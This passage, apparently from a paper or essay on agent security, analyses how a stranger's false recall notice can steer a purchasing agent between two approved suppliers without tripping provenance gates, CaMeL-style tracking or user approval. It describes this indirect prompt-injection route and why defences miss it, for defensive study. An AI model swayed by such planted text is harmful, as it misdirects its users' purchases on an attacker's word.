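These defences are weakest when a stranger's false text leads an agent to do something its user allowed. Suppose the user asks the purchasing agent to order from whichever of two approved suppliers, A or B, is more reliable. The agent reads the false recall notice about A and orders from B. The user authorised an order from either supplier, and B's name and account number come from the company's own list. A gate that traces the payee finds nothing untrusted, because the notice affected the choice of supplier but didn't supply any part of the order.

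Louck's rule covers untrusted memories that push a value, which could be read to include the notice about A. The system would then have to trace influence through the model's reasoning, which Louck leaves to future work. CaMeL's strict setting tracks this kind of influence, but the agent failed most of its ordinary tasks when using it. An agent under such a rule could hardly use a website to choose a supplier.

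As with forged records, asking the user doesn't necessarily help, because a user who has only the agent's explanation would probably approve the order. The approval would be genuine, specific and fresh, but it would still depend on the false notice.

The same thing can happen without any action by the agent. Louck excludes biased answers from the guarantee and reports that they remained common under every defence tested. If the user asks only which supplier is more reliable, the agent can answer B, and the user can then tell it to order from B. That order comes from the user, whose instructions all these systems treat as trusted.

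Limits on authority still reduce the damage. If the agent can order only from two approved suppliers, the false notice can at worst make it choose the less reliable one, whereas an agent that could pay anyone might have sent the money to the attacker. To choose correctly between A and B, the agent needs evidence about the recall itself. Provenance can help it count that evidence properly. Five websites that copied one notice are a single source, as *LaunderBench* stresses, and an official register is another. If the agent finds only the notice, the record will show that a stranger wrote it, but the agent still won't know whether A's parts are safe.
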